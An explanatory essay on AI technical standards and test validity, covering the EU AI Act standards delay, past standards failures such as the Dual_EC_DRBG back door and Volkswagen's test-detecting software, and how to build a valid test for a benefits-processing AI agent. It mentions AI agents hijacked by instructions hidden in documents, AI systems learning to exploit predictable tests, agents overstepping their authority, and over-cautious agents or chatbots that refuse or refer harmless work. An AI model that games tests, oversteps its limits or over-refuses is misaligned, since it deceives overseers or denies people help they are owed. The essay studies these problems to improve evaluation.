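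A European test of the product is most likely to come from prEN 18229-2, the draft standard on accuracy and robustness. Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The standard could make these declarations comparable by specifying how to calculate and report the figures, and how closely the test data must match the patients and scanners the software is sold for. Pass marks would have to come from more specialised standards or from a regulator, because prEN 18229-2 covers everything from exam marking to medical imaging.

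The Commission can influence the result. Its checklist calls for reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance "in an objectively verifiable manner". If it applies that requirement strictly, it should refuse to cite an accuracy standard that merely requires each provider to choose suitable metrics. But strict review would take longer, and rejecting a draft in 2027 would leave companies with nothing to follow. As with NIST's draft, it would be better to set the methods for mature uses first than to publish a vague text covering everything.

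### Why the standards were late

One obvious difficulty was the scope of the request, since each standard was supposed to work for any high-risk system in any sector. The Joint Research Centre found in 2024 that agreeing on new projects and their scope had tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees. The risk draft's scope was revised more than two years after the request, which suggests that this difficulty persisted.

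The need for consensus added to the delay. JTC 21 includes large technology companies, small businesses, consumer groups and trade unions, which disagree about how much a standard should demand. The committees that write European standards for lifts and toys also need consensus, and they finish their work. Consensus is slower in AI mainly because there is less established practice to agree on.

As at ISO, employers pay most of the experts. The EU's StandICT programme has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, or less than €8,000 each on average. The Commission also gives yearly grants to organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. This support helps people attend meetings but is rarely enough to pay an engineer to spend a year developing a test. But other European standards also rely on experts paid by their employers, so this cannot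 explain much of the difference.

The novelty of the work is a better explanation. A committee usually writes down methods that laboratories already use. For AI, the Commission wanted standards that protected fundamental rights, a subject with which engineers have little experience, and it found the main international standard unsuitable. JTC 21 therefore had to invent much of the standards' content. The first standard to appear fits this explanation, because it covered management, the area where practice is oldest.

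The Commission's timetable would probably have failed even without these difficulties. Its May 2023 request allowed about 23 months, while ISO lets a project run for 36 months before its final vote. The EU's legislators reached a political agreement on the AI Act only in December 2023, and the final text entered into force nine months before the deadline for the standards. JTC 21 was therefore writing the details of a law that was still changing. EN 18286 took nearly 41 months from the first request until its citation had legal effect, even though it covers quality management, one of the easiest subjects on the list.

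Every standard missed the deadline because of the timetable, and the ones closest to measurement are still unfinished because the work is new. A government that wants to repeat the European model could avoid the first problem by starting the countdown to the legal deadline only when the text of the law is final. To address the second, it would need to fund research on test methods before the committee begins, because setting a deadline does not produce a way to measure robustness.

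### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders can't easily judge how far lobbying contributed to the delay or weakened the drafts, because JTC 21 doesn't publish its minutes or list of members. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) gave data protection and copyright as the reasons for not publishing them, and said that anyone interested could apply to take part through their national standards body.

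Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society, Euronews (2025) reported. Microsoft and IBM each had four members. The Commission disputes this picture, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

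These figures may conflict less than they appear to. An independent consultant with corporate clients could count as a consultancy in one and as an independent in the other. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. The official membership list doesn't resolve the difference, because it shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The campaign group complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, the clients of consultants, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The group argued that the drafting of harmonised standards should be open because the EU's Court of Justice had treated them as part of EU law in 2016 and had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to them.

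The Commission answered that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the right to see the law does not cover drafts and minutes. It also said that publishing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their national members. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

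Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of the decision in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of what they write. She also encouraged the Commission to use its existing powers to get more transparency from these bodies, and made several suggestions for doing so, which the Commission can decline to follow. She made the request public on 27 November in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

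The Commission's argument is stronger for drafts than for affiliations. CEN and CENELEC earn money by selling standards, but nobody buys a standard to learn who employed the people who wrote it. Publishing affiliations and objections would also help people judge a test. If the accuracy standard lets each company choose its own metrics, hospitals and regulators will want to know whether the experts could not find a better method or the companies did not want one, and the minutes might well show this.

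### Should the Commission write its own specifications?

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or produce inadequate standards. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. A provider that uses neither must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

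In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that the Commission should use this power to address safety and fundamental rights concerns that standards did not cover. It also favoured a European benchmarking institute, which could supply substantive standards where JTC 21 avoided a question or wrote mainly about procedure and documentation. The one finished standard is about procedure, which supports the argument. Common specifications would also leave politically sensitive choices, such as how many errors to tolerate, to an institution that answers to the European Parliament, and their text would be free to read.

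The Commission has been reluctant to adopt common specifications. In its reply, which the Ombudsman received in February 2026, it said it was not planning them "at this stage", because standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would be quicker but carries no presumption of conformity, so a company that followed it would have less legal protection.

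There are good reasons for the Commission to be cautious about writing specifications itself. It would need many of the same experts who are already overworked in JTC 21, and companies might stop sending them if they expected officials to write the rules anyway. European specifications could also differ from international methods, so that a company would have to test the same product twice. Most importantly, the Commission's officials would be as uncertain as the committee about how to test a system such as a large language model used in hiring.

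These objections are much weaker for mature technology. For medical imaging, the Commission could adopt the measures in ISO/IEC TS 4213. The Commission says it has enough expertise to judge whether JTC 21's tests are reproducible. Writing a test is harder than judging one, but it should be able to write a narrow specification based on an existing method.

The timing of the Commission's plan is a more serious weakness. The Commission intends to reconsider common specifications after CEN and CENELEC have delivered the standards and it has found them unsatisfactory. If the risk management standard appears in March 2027 and fails a three-month assessment, the Commission would have about five months to draft a replacement, consult on it and get the member states' approval before the duties for hiring software begin. For medical products it would have until August 2028, but it could meet that date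 only if it started preparing before it knew whether it would need a replacement.

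## Why have standards failed in other fast-moving technologies?

Other governments depended on late standards before the European Union did. In 1988 the United States required its agencies to buy computer networks built to an international standard, but by 1995 it had dropped the rule because the agencies kept choosing the internet. That failure was easy to see because a network that reaches few people is not much use. In cryptography, car emissions and health records, official standards and tests failed for years before the public found out, because people using an approved product had no easy way to check it.

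### The network that agencies had to buy

In the late 1970s, computers from different makers could rarely exchange data. ISO set up a committee to write Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols, or rules for exchanging data, that covered everything from cables to email. JTC 1, the parent of the committee that now writes AI standards, later took over the work.

The American government turned some of these protocols into a purchasing rule called GOSIP. The rule was meant to make systems from different manufacturers work together, cut costs by increasing the number of suppliers, and encourage companies to develop OSI products, according to NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991). From 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify OSI when they bought new networks, unless compliance would harm their work or cost far too much. They could also buy other protocols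 "for the indefinite future". An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI but do its daily work on TCP/IP, the internet's protocols.

GOSIP also had a proper testing programme. NIST kept a register of laboratories, test methods and tested products, and the product list alone ran to more than 80 pages. The internet had no equivalent. Mulvenna and Boland (1996), in the NIST report *Data Communications Strategy*, described internet testing as "ad-hoc and informal". Companies sometimes met for a "bakeoff", where they tried to connect their products to one another, but nobody kept a public record of the results.

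OSI lost to TCP/IP even though OSI had better-documented tests. A product could pass a conformance test by following the OSI documents, whether or not those documents were worth following.

Mulvenna and Boland blamed much of the failure on how the committees worked. A standard could take five years or more, and the need for agreement made the results too complicated. Computer scientists and telephone engineers disagreed about whether a network should set up a connection before sending data, so the committee included both designs, according to Andrew Russell's history *OSI* in IEEE Spectrum. Regional workshops then had to decide which of the many options products should support. Nobody built working versions while the committees were writing, so gaps in the text went unnoticed. Internet engineers built working versions of their standards and corrected the drafts when something broke.

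The failure became obvious gradually. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, a supporter of OSI, got a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?". NIST's *New Panel to Address Federal Open Systems Compatibility* acknowledged that by October 1993 fewer products were on sale for OSI than for the internet, and that many agencies had invested heavily in the internet. Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, wrote that the people who had to make networks work had been "voting with their designs for quite a while". NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994) reported the federal panel's conclusion, reached in May 1994, that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. A year later, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement and let agencies choose among open standards,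 including the internet's.

A government can successfully impose a standard, as the American government did with TCP/IP. The Defense Department's research agency made its contractors switch to it on 1 January 1983. By then engineers had been developing the protocols on a live network for about six years, and the agency had paid to include them in a popular version of Unix. The government mandated TCP/IP when it already worked, but committed to OSI before many OSI products existed.

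TCP/IP's head start may also explain why it beat OSI. In *Fwd*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, Chiappa (2013) argued that this head start was "really a Big Deal", because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. If that is right, OSI might have lost even with a faster committee. TCP/IP won even though it was not better in every respect. Mulvenna and Boland noted that the internet was already running short of addresses, while OSI had plenty.

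### A random-number generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, and computers produce these keys with random-number generators. In 2006 NIST published SP 800-90, a guide that recommended four generators. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts those of other countries.

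According to the guide, nobody would be able to tell a generator's output from truly random bits. The generator Dual_EC_DRBG relied on two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number (adding it to itself that many times) is easy for a computer, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible.

The generator holds a secret number, s. At each step it does two calculations:

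- It computes sQ and releases most of one coordinate of that point as its "random" output.
- It computes sP and uses a coordinate of that point as the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points first picked a number d and then set P = dQ. That person can take a single output, try the roughly 65,000 possible values of the missing part and recover sQ. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore every later output. Nobody else can, because nobody else knows d. Testing the output would not expose the trick, since the numbers look just as random whether or not someone knows d.

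*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) gives NIST's own account of what went wrong. While the standard was still in development, people pointed out the possible back door and a slight bias in the output. NIST and its partners made changes that solved neither problem. They also added a way to choose the points so that users could be sure nobody knew d, the secret number that would open the back door, but it "seems never to have been used".

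Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG in August 2007. NIST kept recommending the generator for another six years. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the NSA had planted the back door. NIST then told everyone to stop using the generator. It removed the generator from a draft revision of its standard in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015.

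In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had tampered with the software in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own value of Q, and cryptographers found that the intruders had replaced that value with another, which would let them read traffic that customers thought was private. Even if the NSA never used its own back door, the design had made it easier for other attackers to add one.

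NIST's director asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to investigate, and the committee recruited seven outside experts, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, and Vint Cerf, who had helped to design TCP/IP. Their reports identified "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses", according to the committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). According to Kelsey, NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and had relied on the NSA for it, and the small group editing the standard had ignored or played down outside criticism. One member of the group championed the generator, and the group wanted existing products to comply with the new standard. Poor records made it hard to work out afterwards who had decided what.

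The advisory committee recommended that NIST hire more specialists so that it could assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". The committee also encouraged open competitions. It did not tell NIST to stop consulting the NSA, which would have been difficult because, as NIST noted, federal law directs it to consult such agencies.

NIST had listed some NSA co-authors of its documents only in the acknowledgements, and it promised to name every co-author in future. It also promised to publish comments, answer each one, and require public analysis of any algorithm from the NSA. Kelsey thought these procedures were mostly "not enough" to prevent a repeat, and put more faith in independent expertise and a change of culture at NIST. That seems right, because NIST had received the crucial warnings under the old procedures and failed to act on them.

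### What an unexplained number cost

Dual_EC_DRBG also cast doubt on standards that were probably sound. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Part of each curve's equation came from putting an arbitrary number, called a "seed", through a hash function, a scrambling procedure that is very hard to reverse. This was meant to reassure people that nobody had chosen an equation for its hidden weakness. However, the NSA had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). In theory, the agency could have tried huge numbers of seeds until one produced a curve that only it knew how to break.

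Most specialists doubted that the NIST curves contained a hidden weakness, since it would have had to escape decades of public research. But Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had some reason for suspicion after Dual_EC_DRBG. The best available explanation for the curves' seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, then forgotten the wording. He died in 2023, and nobody could find a sentence that produced the seeds.

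In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, using its AI model Claude, found that the story was wrong. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with a separate program. P-256 is one of the curves behind the certificates that secure much of the web, according to Valsorda's earlier announcement of a reward for finding the seeds. Its seed was the 1,842nd candidate after a start time of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

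The discovery limits how much anyone could have cheated. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described an attack that would have required choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds, or roughly a billion trillion. Someone who could pick only a start time in 1997 or 1998, and then one of the first few usable seeds, had about 2³⁰ options, or roughly a billion. Valsorda concludes that this is too few to aim for a rare weak curve. His estimate already allows for the fact, still unexplained, that the method produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published.

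The curves were very probably safe, but years of speculation about them had, Valsorda believes, damaged confidence in good cryptography. A German-led group produced alternative curves from the digits of pi and e so that anyone could see where the numbers came from. The NSA could have avoided much of this by writing down the method in 1997. A ministry that sets a limit of two missed cases in a hundred for X-ray software will face similar questions if it does not record why it chose two and how it selected the images.

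### How an open competition chose AES

NIST had already shown that it could do better. In January 1997 it announced a competition to replace DES, the American encryption standard from the 1970s. DES's key was so short that a purpose-built machine could find it by trying every possibility, and the NSA's role in designing DES had raised suspicion for two decades.

Cryptographers from around the world entered 15 designs in NIST's competition. Each team had to publish a full specification, explain its choices and supply working code. The teams then spent two years attacking one another's work at conferences and in papers. Cryptographers in the audience found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's design while they listened to its presentation. NIST picked five finalists in 1999, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It published the result as the Advanced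 Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

The competition took nearly five years, about as long as a typical OSI standard, so speed does not explain its success. One important difference was that competitors had a reason to find faults, because breaking a rival's cipher improved the chances of their own. Critics of Dual_EC_DRBG had nothing to win, and NIST was not obliged to compare it with a competing design in the same category.

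The designers also had to explain their choices. Daemen and Rijmen gave the mathematical origin of the main table in their cipher, and said that others could substitute a different one if they suspected a trapdoor. The NSA offered advice and measured how well the finalists ran in hardware, but it did not design the winner. Because every team submitted code, NIST knew that the standard worked before approving it, whereas the OSI committees approved theirs without knowing this.

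Because the designs are published, researchers have kept looking for weaknesses in them. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, though the attack does not threaten the full cipher. The same project seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme entered in a later NIST competition. Such competitions are meant to find weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme.

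### Cars that passed in the laboratory

The Volkswagen emissions scandal arose because everybody knew exactly what the test involved, so openness would not have prevented it. Laboratories measured nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, by running a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The European sequence lasted about 20 minutes. Regulators promised cleaner air by lowering the permitted emissions every few years, and Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" cars that met even the strict American limit.

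The cars contained software that detected when they were being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), it used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering helped reveal a test because nobody steers a car while its wheels turn on rollers. When these signals matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the car could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount.

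The discovery was partly an accident, because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars built for America were clean. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, but a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times.

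California's regulator investigated after the results came out in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but the regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, only after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale until it explained the difference. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

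Software like this was already illegal in both America and Europe. American regulators had caught makers of lorry engines using similar tricks, and settled with seven of them in 1998. But the European Parliament's inquiry found that no EU authority had looked for it in cars, although the Commission's own researchers had reported high emissions on the road in 2011. The bans had little effect while everyone kept repeating the test that the software could detect.

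A predictable test can become misleading even if no one commits fraud, and this is a more useful lesson for AI than the Volkswagen scandal. In 2016 Britain's Department for Transport tested 37 popular diesel cars and found no Volkswagen-style software in other companies' models. But the newest cars emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit when driven on a track or road, because their makers had designed the emissions controls to work well in test conditions and much less well elsewhere.

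Europe had been preparing an on-road test since 2011, and the scandal helped get it adopted. Since September 2017 new types of car have had to complete a drive of 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways, carrying portable equipment to measure their emissions. The rules initially allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit and later tightened this to 1.43 times. Manufacturers can still exploit the test's limits, such as the range of temperatures in which it counts, but they can no longer predict the exact route and traffic. Since 2020 EU countries have also had to check a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the Commission can test cars itself and fine their makers.

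### Sixteen drug codes

Volkswagen's engineers had to write elaborate software to beat their emissions test, but eClinicalWorks, a large supplier of electronic health records, beat its certification test by typing in 16 codes, according to the US Justice Department.

The American government paid doctors to adopt certified software for health records, which was supposed to reduce errors and let clinics share information. To be certified, a product had to send prescriptions using a standard national set of drug codes. The certification test checked only a few drugs, and companies knew in advance which ones. The Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks entered only the codes used in the test instead of connecting its software to the full list. It also alleged that the software sometimes failed to check for dangerous drug interactions and did not reliably record orders for scans.

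Brendan Delaney, a New York City technician, noticed problems while working with eClinicalWorks's software and sued in 2015 under a law that rewards people for exposing fraud against the government. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in May 2017 to pay $155 million. It also had to accept an independent monitor of its software quality for five years and offer customers free updates or help moving to another supplier.

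Four months after the settlement, the health department's technology office loosened the certification programme to reduce the burden on developers. For more than half of the criteria, it let companies simply declare that their products complied. It also stopped enforcing a requirement for random checks of certified products in use. But a law passed in December 2016 had already called for testing in real clinical settings, and from 2022 developers had to test their products this way each year and publish the results. Developers planned and ran these tests themselves, which made them a weaker check than an unannounced inspection.

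Examiners could have prevented the alleged trick simply by drawing 16 drugs at random from the full list on the day, so that no one could type in the right ones beforehand. The companies could still have known the procedure and the scoring. Encryption works on the same principle, since everyone can know how AES works as long as the key stays secret. Examiners of X-ray software could likewise publish how the test works and keep the images secret.

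### Which of these causes apply to AI?

The four failures had different main causes. The government required OSI too early, NIST gave too much weight to an agency with its own agenda, and Volkswagen and eClinicalWorks knew what their tests would contain. In the last three cases, the authorities also did too little to check products in use.

The risk of acting too early clearly applies to AI, as the EU found when it set a legal deadline for standards that committees had barely begun. But OSI is a poor argument for waiting. A bad network standard costs money and annoys its users, who soon switch to something better. Patients would not know that their hospital's X-ray software was missing collapsed lungs, so they could not correct a bad safety standard by abandoning it. Regulators can also act too late, as they did with car emissions when they kept an old test long after computers had taken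 control of engines. An AI test could easily be premature when a committee adopts it and out of date by the time companies have to pass it. A regulator would do better to introduce a limited test early, with a fixed date for revising it, than to wait for a complete one.

Dependence on an interested party is at least as likely in AI. A government laboratory that needs a developer to explain how its model works is in much the same position as NIST was with the NSA. It can accept the help safely only if its own staff can tell when the developer is wrong. The government does have one advantage in AI that it lacked in cryptography, where the NSA had few equals. Several AI companies compete with one another, so the government could ask them to find faults in tests their rivals propose.

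A government could run a competition for AI test methods, modelled on the one that chose the AES cipher. Teams would publish their methods, and others would try to build a system that scored well without being safe. But a cipher is a short, fixed piece of mathematics, and anyone can verify a successful attack on it. An AI test has to represent a messy situation such as a busy hospital, so experts may reasonably disagree about whether a system that passes is safe. A competition could eliminate tests that are easy to cheat, but it could not prove that the winning test measures the right thing.

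Predictable tests are an even greater problem in AI than they were for cars. Volkswagen's cheating required engineers willing to break the law, but an AI system can learn to exploit a test without anyone intending it. Ordinary competition can have the same effect, as it did with the other diesel cars, if developers keep adjusting a model until its score on a public benchmark improves. Secret test data helps, but a developer that fails cannot easily tell whether its product or the test was at fault, so it needs a way to appeal that does not reveal the questions.

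The on-road emissions test is the hardest to copy for AI. A portable device can measure the same nitrogen oxides in a laboratory and on a motorway. X-ray software allows a fairly close equivalent, because a hospital can compare the software's findings with what doctors later discover about the patient. For a general chatbot, there is often no agreed measure of harm, and the conversations that would reveal harm are private.

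Outsiders also had better access to the products in these cases than they usually have to AI. Independent cryptographers, university engineers and a customer's technician spotted the problems before the bodies responsible for the standards or certificates did. The engineers could test a car on the road without Volkswagen knowing. Someone who wants to test a leading AI model must usually send questions to the developer's computers, where the developer can see who is asking and can change the model at any time. To run the equivalent of a road test, an inspector would need to use an ordinary customer's account and have proof that the model being tested was the one that had passed.

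## When does a test measure safety rather than something easier?

The old emissions test measured the right gas in the wrong conditions. Tests of AI safety can fail earlier, in the choice of what to measure, because no instrument detects safety. Testers have to pick something measurable to stand in for it, and they tend to pick what is easy to score, such as whether a chatbot refuses a crude request or knows the rules. If the stand-in is poor, a system can score well without being safe, even if the questions are secret and nobody cheats.

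### What makes a test valid?

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to) for qualities such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several parts of construct validity, which are easiest to see in a driving test.

Content validity means the tasks cover all the important aspects of the quality being tested. A driving test in an empty car park lacks it because the car park has no junctions, pedestrians or other cars. Predictive validity means the results forecast later performance. If drivers who passed with high scores crash as often as drivers who barely passed, the test has little predictive validity. Discriminant validity means the test doesn't mainly measure something else. A driving test with instructions in difficult English would partly test reading.

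Tests that measure the same property should also broadly agree, which researchers call convergent validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should converge somewhat if they all measure mathematical reasoning. But agreement alone is weak evidence that tests measure the intended property, because two tests can share a fault.

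### Building a test for a benefits agent

Suppose a city's benefits office wants an AI agent to process claims for help with rent. An agent can use software as well as write text, so this one can read a claimant's file, look up income records, send letters and make payments. The office's goal is to keep the agent from acting beyond its authority.

Nobody can test that goal until the office writes down what the agent is authorised to do. The office decides that the agent may approve complete claims of up to £800 a month and ask claimants for missing documents. The agent must pass everything else to a caseworker, including refusals, larger sums, the recovery of overpaid money and requests for a claimant's details. Written rules may differ from practice. If caseworkers routinely accept a landlord's letter when the rules require a lease, the testers must decide which counts as correct.

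The office then lists the harms that overstepping could cause. The agent might pay someone not entitled to help, stop money that a family needs for rent, or give a woman's new address to a violent former partner. An office under pressure to reduce fraud could easily list only the first, because that is the harm it pays for. It should therefore also consult people who advise claimants. Excessive caution does harm too, because an agent that refers every claim to a caseworker never oversteps but leaves people waiting for weeks.

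These harms suggest measuring how often the agent takes or attempts an action it should have left to a caseworker, and how often it refers a claim needlessly. An agent that knows it must not refuse claims may still send a refusal letter when a file looks hopeless, so a quiz on the office's rules, though easy to write and mark, is no substitute for measuring what the agent does.

To build the task set, the testers draw past claims at random from each main type and change the names. They add cases that give an agent a reason to overstep its limits, such as a claim £10 over the limit on the day before an eviction. Some cases should contain planted instructions. According to NIST, many agents are vulnerable to "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. A dishonest claimant could hide one in a scanned payslip. Each case that invites a forbidden action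 needs a matching case in which the same action is allowed, so that an agent can't pass by treating everything as suspicious. Exporting last year's closed claims would be easier, but they contain few such traps because nobody was trying to fool an agent last year.

To score the results, the testers inspect a copy of the payment system, since the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. They also need a formula, and a common one can mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (*p*, the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (*r*, the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

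F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. If about half of the office's test claims needed a caseworker, an agent that referred every claim would get a similar score. Reporting overstepping and needless referrals separately would show that this agent never oversteps but refers every claim it should have handled itself.

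Averages can also hide failures. In a test of office work by Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the marking criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. One unauthorised action can ruin a claim even if the agent handles the other 19 steps correctly. The office should therefore count the claims with any unauthorised action rather than the average share of correct steps.

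The office should then set its thresholds before seeing any results, or it may settle on whatever the supplier's product achieves. It might tolerate one wrongly approved payment in 1,000 claims but no disclosure of an address. Showing that a product meets such limits would take many test cases. The office must also fix the test settings. The Decoder reported an experiment in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same science benchmark under different settings. With a pass mark of 77%, the model could have passed or failed depending only on the settings.

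Finally, the office decides what will follow from each result. An agent that passes may approve small claims for six months, while one that fails may only draft letters for caseworkers to check. The office should commit to these consequences before testing, because by the time the results arrive it may have paid for the system and cut its staff. It also must not use the result for other purposes. Wang and colleagues treat validity as specific to each use of a score, so a pass for one version of the agent handling rent claims would not justify using that agent for disability benefits or giving it access to bank records.

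Developers already run tests that resemble this one. OpenAI tested its model on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model caused fewer "misaligned outcomes" than the other leading models tested. This result could help the office choose which agent to try first, but it can't replace the office's own test, because OpenAI didn't design its tasks around the office's limits.

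### What do present benchmarks measure?

Most benchmark makers skip some of these steps. To measure how common this is, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used keywords, an AI screening tool and then human readers to narrow these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. The team's 29 experts answered 21 questions about each paper.

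Of the papers reviewed, 78% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment, meaning how well a model follows human intentions and values, often had this problem because people disagree about terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave margins of uncertainty when comparing models, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

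The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences, and it stopped at 2024. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the general picture would hold even with fairly large errors. The review also describes how carefully people built the benchmarks, which doesn't establish what the scores measure.

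In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested their suspicion that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, which would mean poor discriminant validity. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language, and found the weighted sum of scores that best captured the differences between models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

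| Benchmark | What its makers set out to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Understanding of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text supplies the answer | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text is ambiguous | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the correlation between two capability benchmarks averaged 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely correlated with general capability as capability benchmarks were with one another. A company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores on these tests as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

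Capability sometimes makes a system safer, as a defender of these benchmarks could point out. An agent that reads payslips accurately will make fewer wrongful payments, and a test of payslip reading shouldn't be discarded just because capable models do well on it. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but argue that such a test adds little to what a buyer already knows from the capability scores. Capability also doesn't always help. The more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, and a benefits agent with that habit might give in to a persistent claimant.

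The ETHICS result also supports the advice to test behaviour rather than knowledge. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, which capable models can do, while the sycophancy benchmark tests how a model tends to behave.

More recent work suggests that the labels on safety benchmarks are unreliable as well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the quality each was supposed to measure and compared their rankings of the models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Two "bias" tests could properly measure different kinds of bias, so weak agreement does not prove that either test is bad. But a regulator who required "a bias test" would get very different results depending on which test a company picked.

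Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result companies publish when they release a model, and that its accuracy score followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed the other bias benchmarks. This fits the earlier finding by Ren and colleagues. When the text supplies the answer, a model can do well on BBQ just by reading carefully.

Combining several safety scores would not solve the problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that the benchmarks measure three separate abilities. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A chatbot that refuses harmless requests is like the agent that refers every claim. If the two scores were averaged, a strict model and a lax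 one could get the same result.

Safety benchmarks for agents are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three of them and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, judging only 4% of them correctly. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that attempts it and fails, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the task.

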